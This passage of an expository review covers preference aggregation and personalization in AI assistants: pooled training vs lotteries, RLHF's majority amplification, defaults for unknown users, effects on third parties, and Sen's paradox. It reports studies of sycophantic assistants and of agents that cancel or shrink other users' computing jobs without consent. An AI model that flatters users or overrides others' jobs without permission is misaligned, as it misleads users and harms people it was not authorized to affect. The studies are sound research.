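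If Ana supplies 60% of the labels for each query, Ben supplies 40%, and both always choose their favourite, the fitted weights are about 0.41 for directness and zero for accuracy, the same as in the model that replaced the lottery. In general, pooled training becomes a random dictatorship if labelers are perfectly consistent and each person's share of the labels is the same for every query.

Changing the shares from query to query can help or hurt. A developer who used only Ana's labels for the first query and only Ben's for the second would get a model that always gives the more accurate answer. But if their tastes were swapped, the same shares would produce the less accurate answer every time. The developer can avoid that mistake by looking at people's preferences before setting the shares, but then people may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

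The result changes when labelers are inconsistent. If Ana and Ben follow the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana chooses the direct answer 87% of the time for the first query, where a lot is at stake, and 52% of the time for the second. Ben chooses it 48% of the time for the first and 13% for the second. The pooled model gives the direct answer to 71% of first queries and 37% of second ones, so it now favours accuracy. Ana's welfare is 0.19 and Ben's is 0.12, both higher than under the lottery.

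But strategic users have a reason to stop hesitating in this way. Ana can raise her welfare to 0.28 by always choosing the direct answer, which lowers Ben's to −0.16. Ben's best reply is to always choose caveats, and the result is the lottery again, with 0.1 for Ana and −0.1 for Ben. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, everyone gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Pooled training is strategyproof only in the limit where labels carry no information about strength of preference, and in this example the compromise depended on that information.

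### Why trained assistants favour the majority instead

The equivalence depends on three assumptions:

- The features are fixed and include everything people care about. If training also changes how the model represents text, the theorems hold only approximately.
- The queries in use are as common as they were in training. In the example with directness alone, if only the second query remained, the single model would deliver 0.24 units of directness and the lottery 0.20.
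- The model samples its answers. If it always gave its most probable answer, a 60% chance of directness would become 100%.

Ordinary RLHF violates the third assumption almost as badly, because it trains the assistant to maximize the reward instead of reproducing labelers' choices. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical settings at the equivalent of β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, if the population is split 80/20 and the original model is equally likely to give either response, the trained assistant gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. With the same β, Ana and Ben's assistant nearly always answers directly, which makes their welfare 0.48 and −0.48 respectively. The reward model contains the information needed for a lottery, but the next stage of training discards most of it.

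The trained model's responses also depend on the original model's probabilities. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case that it calls preference collapse. Suppose the original model is 99 times as likely to give a response with caveats as a direct one. Even at β = 1, with 60% of people preferring directness, the trained model gives caveats 98.5% of the time. Odds this lopsided can easily arise with long responses, because a response's probability is the product of many word probabilities.

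Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the penalty for drifting from the original model, because one setting controls both how close the trained model stays to the original and how varied its answers are. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate setting for each. With the variety setting at 1 and a neutral original model, an 80/20 split in preferences produces an 80/20 split in answers.

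In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a setting between standard training and proportional answers worked best. Quality fell when the answers varied too much. They suggest that noise may explain this, since annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the training data and many of these disagreements were probably mistakes. A model that samples in proportion to the labels reproduces the mistakes that following the majority would filter out.

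### Tests on four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual feature weights from people's choices in four settings. Participants chose which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which group of characters to save in trolley problems (the Moral Machine dataset), and which chatbot response they preferred (Community Alignment). The researchers then calculated each person's welfare under different rules. The table compares an equal lottery with the model that maximizes total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a query. The last column shows how well the estimated weights predicted choices that weren't used to fit them.

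| Data | Welfare lost by the lottery | Majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are far from the unbounded worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much each one mattered. This agreement didn't always keep the loss small, because two people can agree that a food recipient's poverty and distance both matter and still choose different recipients.

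The model that maximizes total welfare, the model from pooled training, and the lottery each left some of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss would. In all four datasets, the lottery spread welfare more evenly than the other two rules when people's choices were nearly deterministic.

All these figures depend on treating the estimated weights as people's real preferences. In the trolley data, the weights predicted only 60% of choices, when guessing would get 50%, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably estimation error. The same may be true of Community Alignment, where Eldagla and colleagues found individual differences added nothing to a shared reward model's accuracy. Some annotators who seem harmed may have fairly ordinary tastes that the method measured badly. Assuming that preferences are weighted sums of features looks like a smaller problem.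 When the researchers added squared features, predictions clearly improved only for kidneys, and a model built without them never lost more than 4% of total welfare.

### What a floor on welfare costs

A developer can also maximize total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. In the impact framework, each floor adds a linear constraint on the possible impacts, so standard methods can still solve the problem. The solution also maximizes a weighted total in which people at the floor count for more.

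How much extra weight a welfare floor gives dissenters depends on how isolated they are. Suppose 99 people want direct answers, one person wants caveats, and all of them care equally. Always answering directly gives the 99 a welfare of 0.5 each and the other person −0.5, for an average of 0.49. If nobody's welfare may fall below zero, the assistant has to choose between the two styles by coin toss, and average welfare falls to zero. The one dissenter then has as much weight as the other 99 people combined, up from 1% of the total.

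Wojtowicz and colleagues found a milder version of this with Community Alignment. Floors removed the harm they were meant to remove, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of the loss. Leaving out one of these annotators would have helped almost everybody else. However, such people are hard to identify from the data. When the researchers split each annotator's comparisons into random halves, the estimates of who affected whom from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.39.

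The developer could instead guarantee everyone at least the welfare they would get from the lottery. Ana and Ben would then get the more accurate answer every time, because it gives each of them 0.45, which is more than either would get from the lottery. This keeps the lottery's protection for minorities and allows the compromise, but it isn't strategyproof. If Ana claimed to care a hundred times as much about directness as she does, the developer would choose a model that raised her true welfare to 0.48 and cut Ben's to −0.1, the least the guarantee allows.

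### Drawing from a small set of reward models

A lottery over people requires knowing who made which comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of annotators who preferred each response. They train several reward models and give each a weight, so that for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models preferring one of them matches the share of people who do. They call this pairwise calibration. The developer trains an assistant on each reward model, and can then draw an assistant by weight for each request. (The developer could also show users several assistants' answers, or let them pick an assistant.)

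A few models are enough for a good approximation. If the developer could draw k annotators at random and use their true reward functions, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 annotators. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with every share known.

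Their practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains each later model on the remaining errors, and adjusts all the weights after each step. They built sets of eight models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Sets of two to four models were already better calibrated than any single model that always picks one response could be, and the gains tapered off at about six. Such a single model is easy to beat, since its squared error on a 60/40 split is at least 0.16. The experiments don't show that a set of models is better calibrated than a single model that samples its answers, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework.

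The reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. If Ana and Ben contribute equally, the direct answer gets half the votes for both queries. One calibrated set has a model that always prefers directness and another that always prefers caveats. A second set has a model that always prefers accuracy and another that always prefers inaccuracy. Both sets fit the data perfectly and have the same expected effect on Ana and Ben. But with the second set, half of the answers come from an assistant trained to be inaccurate, which neither of them wants.

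Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop reward models that disagree sharply with the population and still keep some calibration. The guarantee is too weak to help much where people often disagree. If the calibration error is 0.01 and the best single reward model disagrees with 20% of judgements, the guarantee still allows two thirds of the total weight to go to models that disagree with 85% of judgements.

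### Training on a randomly drawn panel

Citizens' assemblies use a different kind of lottery, called sortition, which draws a whole panel that matches the population on traits such as age and education. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition to choose labelers. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. Soft Panel uses everyone's comparisons, weighted by each person's chance of being on a panel.

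Averaged over all possible panels, the Hard Panel training objective equals the Soft Panel objective, but the trained assistants can still behave differently on average. With a panel of one user, drawn from the sixty who want directness and the forty who want caveats, Hard Panel becomes a random dictatorship and produces a direct assistant 60% of the time. Soft Panel becomes pooled training, which almost always gives direct answers at β = 10, the strength that Sana and colleagues used. The two methods become more similar as panels grow, because each panel then merges its own members' preferences.

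The researchers drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM participants, using American quotas for seven traits. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the data and asked the resulting models 3,000 questions, based on 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 judged which answers followed the principles best. It ranked the Hard Panel model above the model trained on everyone's data 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model above that same model 52.0% of the time.

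Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of Hard Panel's advantage, since Soft Panel aims at the same demographic balance and gained only two points over an even split. Even Soft Panel's small gain may have another cause, because both methods gave each person's comparisons equal total weight before applying the panel weights, while ordinary training counted every comparison equally. Hard Panel's model was trained on each comparison about twenty times, compared with twice for the model trained on the full data. Shortening its training to compensate left the ranking unchanged, but the researchers drew only one panel, so its advantage may be due to a lucky draw. Only 56 of the panel's members were based in the United States.

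## What the model does for a user it knows nothing about

Random dictatorship works the same way whoever is asking, but a personalized reward model needs information about the user, and often it has none. First-time users have no history, and none builds up between visits for people who don't have an account or who refuse data collection.

A user's history can also mislead the model. If Ana and Ben share a tablet, their combined choices look like those of one person who can't decide between directness and caveats. Users also ask kinds of questions that their history doesn't cover. Ana may like direct answers about recipes but want every caveat about a medicine.

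The developer has to choose a default behaviour for users the model has no information about. Different types of user would want different defaults, and the developer can't yet tell them apart.

### Five possible defaults

Suppose a new user is equally likely to be any of the hundred people in the running example. The sixty who prefer direct answers value a direct answer at 1 and one with caveats at 0.7, because caveats only slow them down. The forty who prefer caveats value an answer with caveats at 1 and a direct answer at 0.2, because they might act on a direct answer without knowing the risks. Asking the user which answer they want reduces the value they get by 0.1, because it takes their time and attention.

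| Default | Response | Value to the sixty | Value to the forty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | Caveats | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Favourite of the most common type | Direct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn type | Direct 60% of the time | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Best response for the worst-off type | Caveats | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Ask first | Whichever the user wants | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

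A developer with only the pooled comparisons would see the direct answer win 60% of them and might choose it over the response with the highest average value.

Maximizing the average and protecting the worst-off type lead to the same response here only because the forty are numerous enough. If more than 73% of users wanted directness, the direct answer would have the higher average value, but a developer who cared most about the worst-off type would still include caveats, however few people needed them.

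Asking has the best average in the table. Compared with always giving caveats, it leaves the sixty better off by 0.2 but the forty worse off by 0.1. The developer also decides which options the question offers, and a question about caveats doesn't help someone who mainly wants sources.

All these calculations depend on the mix of types among unknown users, who may differ from the users the developer has data on. For example, people who refuse data collection may be more cautious than average. If 60% of them wanted caveats but the most common type in the developer's data did not, that type's favourite response would be wrong for most of them.

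### Why rare tastes take longer to recognize

A poor default would matter little if the assistant quickly learned what each user wanted, but it takes longer to recognize rare tastes than common ones. Suppose 90% of users belong to one type and 10% to another, and each choice a user makes points to the correct type 80% of the time.

The odds that a new user belongs to the minority start at 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a choice that points to the minority multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a choice that points to the majority divides them by 4. If Ben belongs to the minority and his choices all point to it, the odds rise to 4 to 9 after one choice, 16 to 9 after two and 64 to 9 after three. These odds are equivalent to probabilities of 31%, 64% and 88%.

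An assistant that acts on whichever user type is more likely therefore gives Ben the majority's favourite response until he has made at least two choices. Majority users get the right response from the start and still get it after a misleading first choice. The table shows the percentage of users who get the right response.

| Choices observed | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
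| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| 4 | 97 | 82 | 96 |
| 6 | 98 | 90 | 97 |

The developer could ignore the population's mix and treat both types as equally likely. After one choice, 80% of each type would get the right response. The minority would do far better, but the share of all users who get the right response would fall from 90% to 80%. The training objective in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* partly does this by weighting every learned profile equally, however many people fit each one. But several profiles could still end up near a common taste.

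Acting on the more likely type also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the majority wants directness, the minority wants caveats, and the values are the same as in the table of defaults. A direct answer is 0.8 worse than caveats for a minority user, while caveats are 0.3 worse than a direct answer for a majority user. Caveats are better on average once the chance that the user is in the minority exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. Ben now needs to make only one choice to get caveats, but a fifth of majority users get unwanted caveats after their first choice.

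A bad default can also make a minority look smaller than it is. If half of the minority quit using the assistant after a poor first answer and everyone else stayed, the odds that a remaining user belongs to the minority would be 1 to 18. If a developer updated the model with this figure, it would give a new user like Ben only a 47% chance of being in the minority after two choices, so Ben would need to make a third.

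### How much feedback new users supply

Many real users give too little feedback for the model to move beyond its default. When Ryan and colleagues built written profiles for their training data, 41% of the comparisons in PRISM and 82% of those in Chatbot Arena came from people with too little history for a useful profile. Users who qualified often had only 5 to 15 comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, five comparisons were enough for a language model with a profile to predict choices better than one without, and each further comparison added about 0.8 percentage points.

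Methods that work well for existing users can fail for new ones. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* reports that the shared-feature method PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but 81.1% of new users' choices. Pooled training, which doesn't personalize, scored 90.5% for new users and so would have served them better. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the most accurate method for existing users, P-RLHF, had no built-in way to adapt to new ones.

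The simulated users in Barreto and colleagues' experiments had to rank only about 30 examples to get a well-adapted model, and further examples helped only slightly. Results for real people are less encouraging. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests on PRISM, where users average 5.7 conversations, the variational method predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for pooled training.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The variational method takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a new user's weights once the language model has processed their comparisons. Methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment take around a tenth of a second.

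### Guessing from personal traits

A developer could try to predict a new user's preferences from traits such as age, sex or nationality. Ryan and colleagues gave language models the demographic details of PRISM users and had the models predict those users' choices. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for one with 8 billion, but fell from 54.4% to 53.9% for one with 70 billion. The largest model did better when given a few of the user's past comparisons.

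A trait that correlates with taste can still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority in the 90/10 example have some trait. Learning that Ben has it raises the chance that he is in the minority from 10% to only 14%. An assistant that treated everyone with the trait as a minority user would be wrong about 86% of them.

Guessing is easier to defend when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* describes a system that estimates from cues in conversations whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI wants its models to be more cautious with teenagers, even when that makes them less helpful. As an invented example, if 10% of users were teenagers and the system classified 80% of teenagers and 80% of adults correctly, 69% of the users it flagged as under 18 would be adults.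 The developer has to decide how many adults it will treat as teenagers to protect one more teenager.

### When to ask

In the 90/10 example, asking one question whose answer is 80% reliable doesn't help if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, because neither answer would change the response. To do better, the assistant would have to ask a follow-up question whenever the first answer pointed to the minority. This takes about 126 questions per 100 users. The assistant then gives the right response to about six more minority users and the wrong one to about four majority users who would otherwise have got the right one.

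A single question is enough if its answer is more than 90% reliable. The answer to "Do you want caveats?" may be that reliable when people know what they want, but a choice between two long responses probably isn't. Choosing the most informative questions also helps, as it did in one of Poddar and colleagues' robot tasks.

An assistant can sometimes make an assumption and tell the user what it is instead of asking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarizes OpenAI's advice to developers on long tasks. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

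*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an example from OpenAI's guidelines in which a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore the email or add the note without asking. The blogger finds the example odd, since someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order pad Thai. Asking takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could be fatal, so it makes sense to ask even if the allergy probably belongs to someone else who uses the account.

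### The defaults that OpenAI publishes

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and explains its reasoning in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec combines a fairly small set of fixed rules with a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. For example, the models normally shouldn't abuse users, but someone who asks for a comic insult should generally get one. Users have to override some defaults explicitly, as thezvi notes, while context alone can override the weaker ones.

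According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version of the Model Spec set a warm, empathetic conversational style as the default. The revision of 29 October 2026 removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it because it thinks style should depend on each user's language, culture and preferences, as shown by their feedback and context.

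A model has to answer in some style even when it knows nothing about the user. OpenAI's guides describe GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted responses and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as more concise and direct by default. An app that switches to the newer model therefore favors anonymous users who like brevity over those who like detail. Without a written default, the style strangers get depends on how OpenAI trained the model and what the app's developer tells it.

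On some subjects, OpenAI wants its model to treat familiar users the same way as strangers. In one of its examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both supporters' and critics' views unless the user explicitly requests a partisan answer. A reward model fitted to that user's choices might well learn to favour the partisan answer.

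OpenAI also holds that personalized answers should be at least as good as the default. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes a principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. PReF fell short of this standard for new users on average, and a method that meets it on average can still fail for people with rare tastes.

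*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its models' defaults and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey makes the defaults more representative, but it also combines people's preferences, and OpenAI chooses the questions and decides which changes to adopt. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully follow the revised document, so the published defaults are partly aspirations.

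### Changing the default

Users can change much of this themselves. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compares the options in popular assistants. ChatGPT users can write instructions that apply to every conversation, up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. Claude, Gemini and Grok have similar settings. Memory of earlier conversations is on by default on Claude's personal plans, but users can turn it off.

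The best default depends on how many people change these settings, but public figures are hard to find. Suppose a tenth of users who get an unsuitable default change it and lose nothing by doing so. In the 60/40 example, a direct default then gives an average value of 0.71, and a default of caveats gives 0.84. But the 40% who prefer caveats have more at stake, so they may be more willing to change the setting. If half of them would change a direct default, and a tenth of the other 60% would change a default of caveats, both defaults give about 0.84.

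The averages don't show which users are worst served. With the direct default, twenty people never change the setting and keep getting answers worth only 0.2 to them. Some of them may not know the setting exists, or may not realize that their answers lack caveats they would have wanted.

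## Effects on people other than the user

An assistant can affect people other than its user, even if it knows exactly what the user wants. The argument for personalization assumes that it affects only the user. When other people are affected, giving everyone their favourite response may be impossible, or may leave everyone worse off.

An assistant's response to one user can have effects on other people, which economists call externalities. The response may directly harm someone, for example by helping the user spread a false accusation. It may use up something that other people want, such as an appointment. It may change what a community believes and how its members argue. People may also object to what an assistant tells somebody else, even if it has no other effect on them.

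Training data can also cause externalities, which Wojtowicz and colleagues measure by comparing one person's welfare with and without another person's data. In the earlier example where Ana supplies 60% of the labels and Ben 40%, including Ben's labels lowers Ana's welfare from 0.5 to 0.1. Separate models would remove this effect, but not the effects that responses have on people other than the user.

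### Harm to a third party

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to write a restaurant review that names a waiter. A harsh review is worth 1 to her and a measured one 0.6. The harsh review harms the waiter by 2 and the measured one by 0.5. If the assistant gives the harm to the waiter a weight of w, it compares 1 − 2w with 0.6 − 0.5w, so it writes the harsh review when w is below about 0.27.

A reward model fitted to Ana's comparisons learns whatever weight her choices give the waiter's interests, and that weight may be zero while she is angry. The waiter supplies no comparisons under pooled training either, but pooling combines the choices of many users, some of whom have waited tables or sympathize with people who do. The waiter loses this indirect protection when the model is personalized.

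The same problem arises when people ask for advice about a quarrel, because the assistant gets only one side's account. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily, made participants less willing to repair a past conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the study compared this assistant with one prompted to avoid sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved better with no assistant. Pooled fine-tuning also increased sycophancy in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, so personalization isn't the only cause.

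*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The assistant remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of each participant's survey answers for another, and had no personal information about a control group. How close participants felt to the assistant, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The researchers also found that taking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to ask other people for it. That could matter to friends and relatives, but the trial measured only the users.

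In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers optimize for each user's satisfaction and at best check the effects on society afterwards. They want providers to offer an optional mode that serves users' long-term well-being and limits harm to others. Making the mode optional respects the user's autonomy, but it protects other people only if the user turns it on.

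### Competition for a shared resource

If Ana and Ben both want the same meeting room at nine, only one of their assistants can book it. When each assistant books as early as it can, speed determines whose preference is satisfied.

Paliskara and colleagues studied conflicts of this kind in 77 scenarios, using five AI models. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams. The researchers hadn't trained the agents on different users' tastes, so the experiments test the effects of giving each user a separate agent rather than those of personalized reward models.

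In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one case, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the budget was 100 million. Other scenarios involved programmers who needed their changes in a software release before a deadline, and patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models, with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a percentage of the best possible. The last row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot they took got a new one.

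| Shared resource | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

Without messages, the computing teams managed only 7% and 2%. In the remaining scenarios, agents arranged a group's meals or trips, and one user asked for something specific, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators met this request about twice as often as teams did.

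Many agents in the computing teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better total could come at the expense of the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

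Better instructions closed the gap at the clinic. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for an urgent patient, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95.3% of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 91.8%, well above their coordinators' rates. These results show that giving each user a separate agent need not cause failure. They don't show that teams are better, because the coordinators ran without these instructions.

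Lack of information wasn't the main problem for Opus 5 either. When patients' details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80% of the cases where an urgent patient missed the deadline. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment. The new instructions corrected this partly by making agents follow through and partly by giving them a rule that urgent cases displace routine ones.

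The computing teams also did better with a priority rule. When an extra agent was in charge and had instructions to put the most valuable work first, groups of four and eight beat the coordinator. The failures over meals and trips had a simpler cause, which was that agents often placed an order before reading messages about the request. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change.

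Even measuring these failures required a rule for weighing people's interests. Paliskara and colleagues had to assign a value to each researcher's jobs before they could calculate the best possible result. Someone who thought every researcher deserved an equal share of the budget would score the same runs differently.

Agents built on the same model can also make each other worse off by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents repeatedly chose between two roads. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave every agent a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers might switch to that road raised the average to 95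 minutes, because about 96% of the agents chose the other one. With the agents split 47 to 3, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't settle on one road.

Groups of people who saw the same warning stayed close to an even split. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. The overall average of 71 minutes was lower than 95, but people who had delegated the choice to an agent would have borne most of the remaining delay.

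*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a later experiment in which nine agents each had one job and a choice of two servers, one with room for six jobs and one with room for two. If seven agents chose the larger server and two chose the smaller, eight jobs would get done. After learning that the larger server had recovered from a failure, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in every run, so only six jobs got done. In tests of two other models, agents spread out their requests and completed more jobs when each was given a different number, with no instructions about how to use it. Variety among the agents therefore helped even when it didn't reflect any difference between their users.

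Großmann (2026) argues more generally, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that systems that each behave as intended can still cause harm collectively. The road and server experiments support this. The clinic results suggest that a common procedure can sometimes prevent such harm if somebody has the authority to impose it.

### Shared knowledge and public debate

What an assistant tells its users also affects what they tell each other and how they vote. The usual worry about personalization is the filter bubble, in which people mostly see information that fits their existing views.

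In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an assistant that argued for one side. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing the participant's personality had little or no effect on these ratings. A reward model fitted to judgements like these would learn to reward agreement with each user.

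There is less evidence that personalized assistants change people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a 2025 study of conversations between people and chatbots, people's views shifted by 0.18 points on the study's scale when the chatbot was personalized and by 0.12 when it wasn't. Even the larger shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbots' stated positions shifted by 1.46 and 1.20 points respectively, so they moved towards people far more than people moved towards them. Users therefore encounter less disagreement, though this may not radicalize anyone.

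A chatbot can also use personal data to persuade rather than to please. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after exposure to a model's arguments. The researchers randomly varied the model, its rhetorical strategy and whether it used the participant's personal data. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, personalization had a small effect compared with the other factors. But Eder and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated people and was significantly more persuasive when it knew their age, sex and similar details.

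Small effects on individuals can still matter to everyone else. Suppose an election stands at 51 to 49, and personalized persuasion moves one vote in a hundred from the leading side to the losing side. The average voter has hardly changed, but the election is now a tie, which affects people who never used the assistant.

Chatbots that disagree with their users can have more influence. Participants in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) trusted an opposing chatbot less than the alternatives but changed their opinions more after talking to it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots took partisan identities and positions in conversations with American Democrats and Republicans. Polarization fell when the chatbots challenged partisan expectations. A developer who wanted a less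 polarized public might therefore have to give people assistants they would rate lower.

Giving everyone the same model can make people more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions in tasks such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic and 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

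This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information. Its users were more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less and was no longer clearly different from the gap among people who hadn't used a chatbot. This suggests that an assistant personalized to agree with its user might preserve existing differences rather than widen them. However, each decision followed a single conversation, and years of use could have other effects.

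Convergence helps when people converge on the right answer to a factual question, but it can also spread a mistake, and a question such as how much to give a stranger may have no right answer. In any case, the amount of agreement in a society is the same for everyone in it, so personalization can't satisfy both Ana, who wants broad consensus, and Ben, who wants lively disagreement.

### Sen's paradox

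Some people care what others read or hear for its own sake. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that such preferences create a conflict between individual freedom and unanimity. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
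- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would enjoy it but would prefer that Prude read it. If each controls their own reading, "Lewd reads it" must beat "nobody reads it", because Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. "Nobody reads it" must in turn beat "Prude reads it", because Prude prefers leaving it unread. So Lewd reads the book, even though both would prefer that Prude read it.

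Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both give two or more people control over at least one private choice each and always respect unanimous preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to two people who train one model by ranking its statements about a political party. But because they share the model, its statements aren't obviously private to either person. Personalized assistants fit the theorem better because each user receives separate responses.

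Suppose Ana and Ben support opposing parties, and each has an assistant that can give them partisan or balanced news. Each gains 1 from getting partisan news and 3 if the other gets balanced news. The table shows their total gains, with Ana's first.

| | Ben gets partisan news | Ben gets balanced news |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gets partisan news | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Ana gets balanced news | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

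Ana gains 1 by choosing partisan news for herself, whichever news Ben gets, and the same is true for Ben. Perfect personalization therefore leaves each of them with a payoff of 1, whereas they would each get 3 if both received balanced news. Gârbacea's claim that personalization makes nobody worse off is false in this case, even though each assistant has an accurate model of its user's tastes and follows it.

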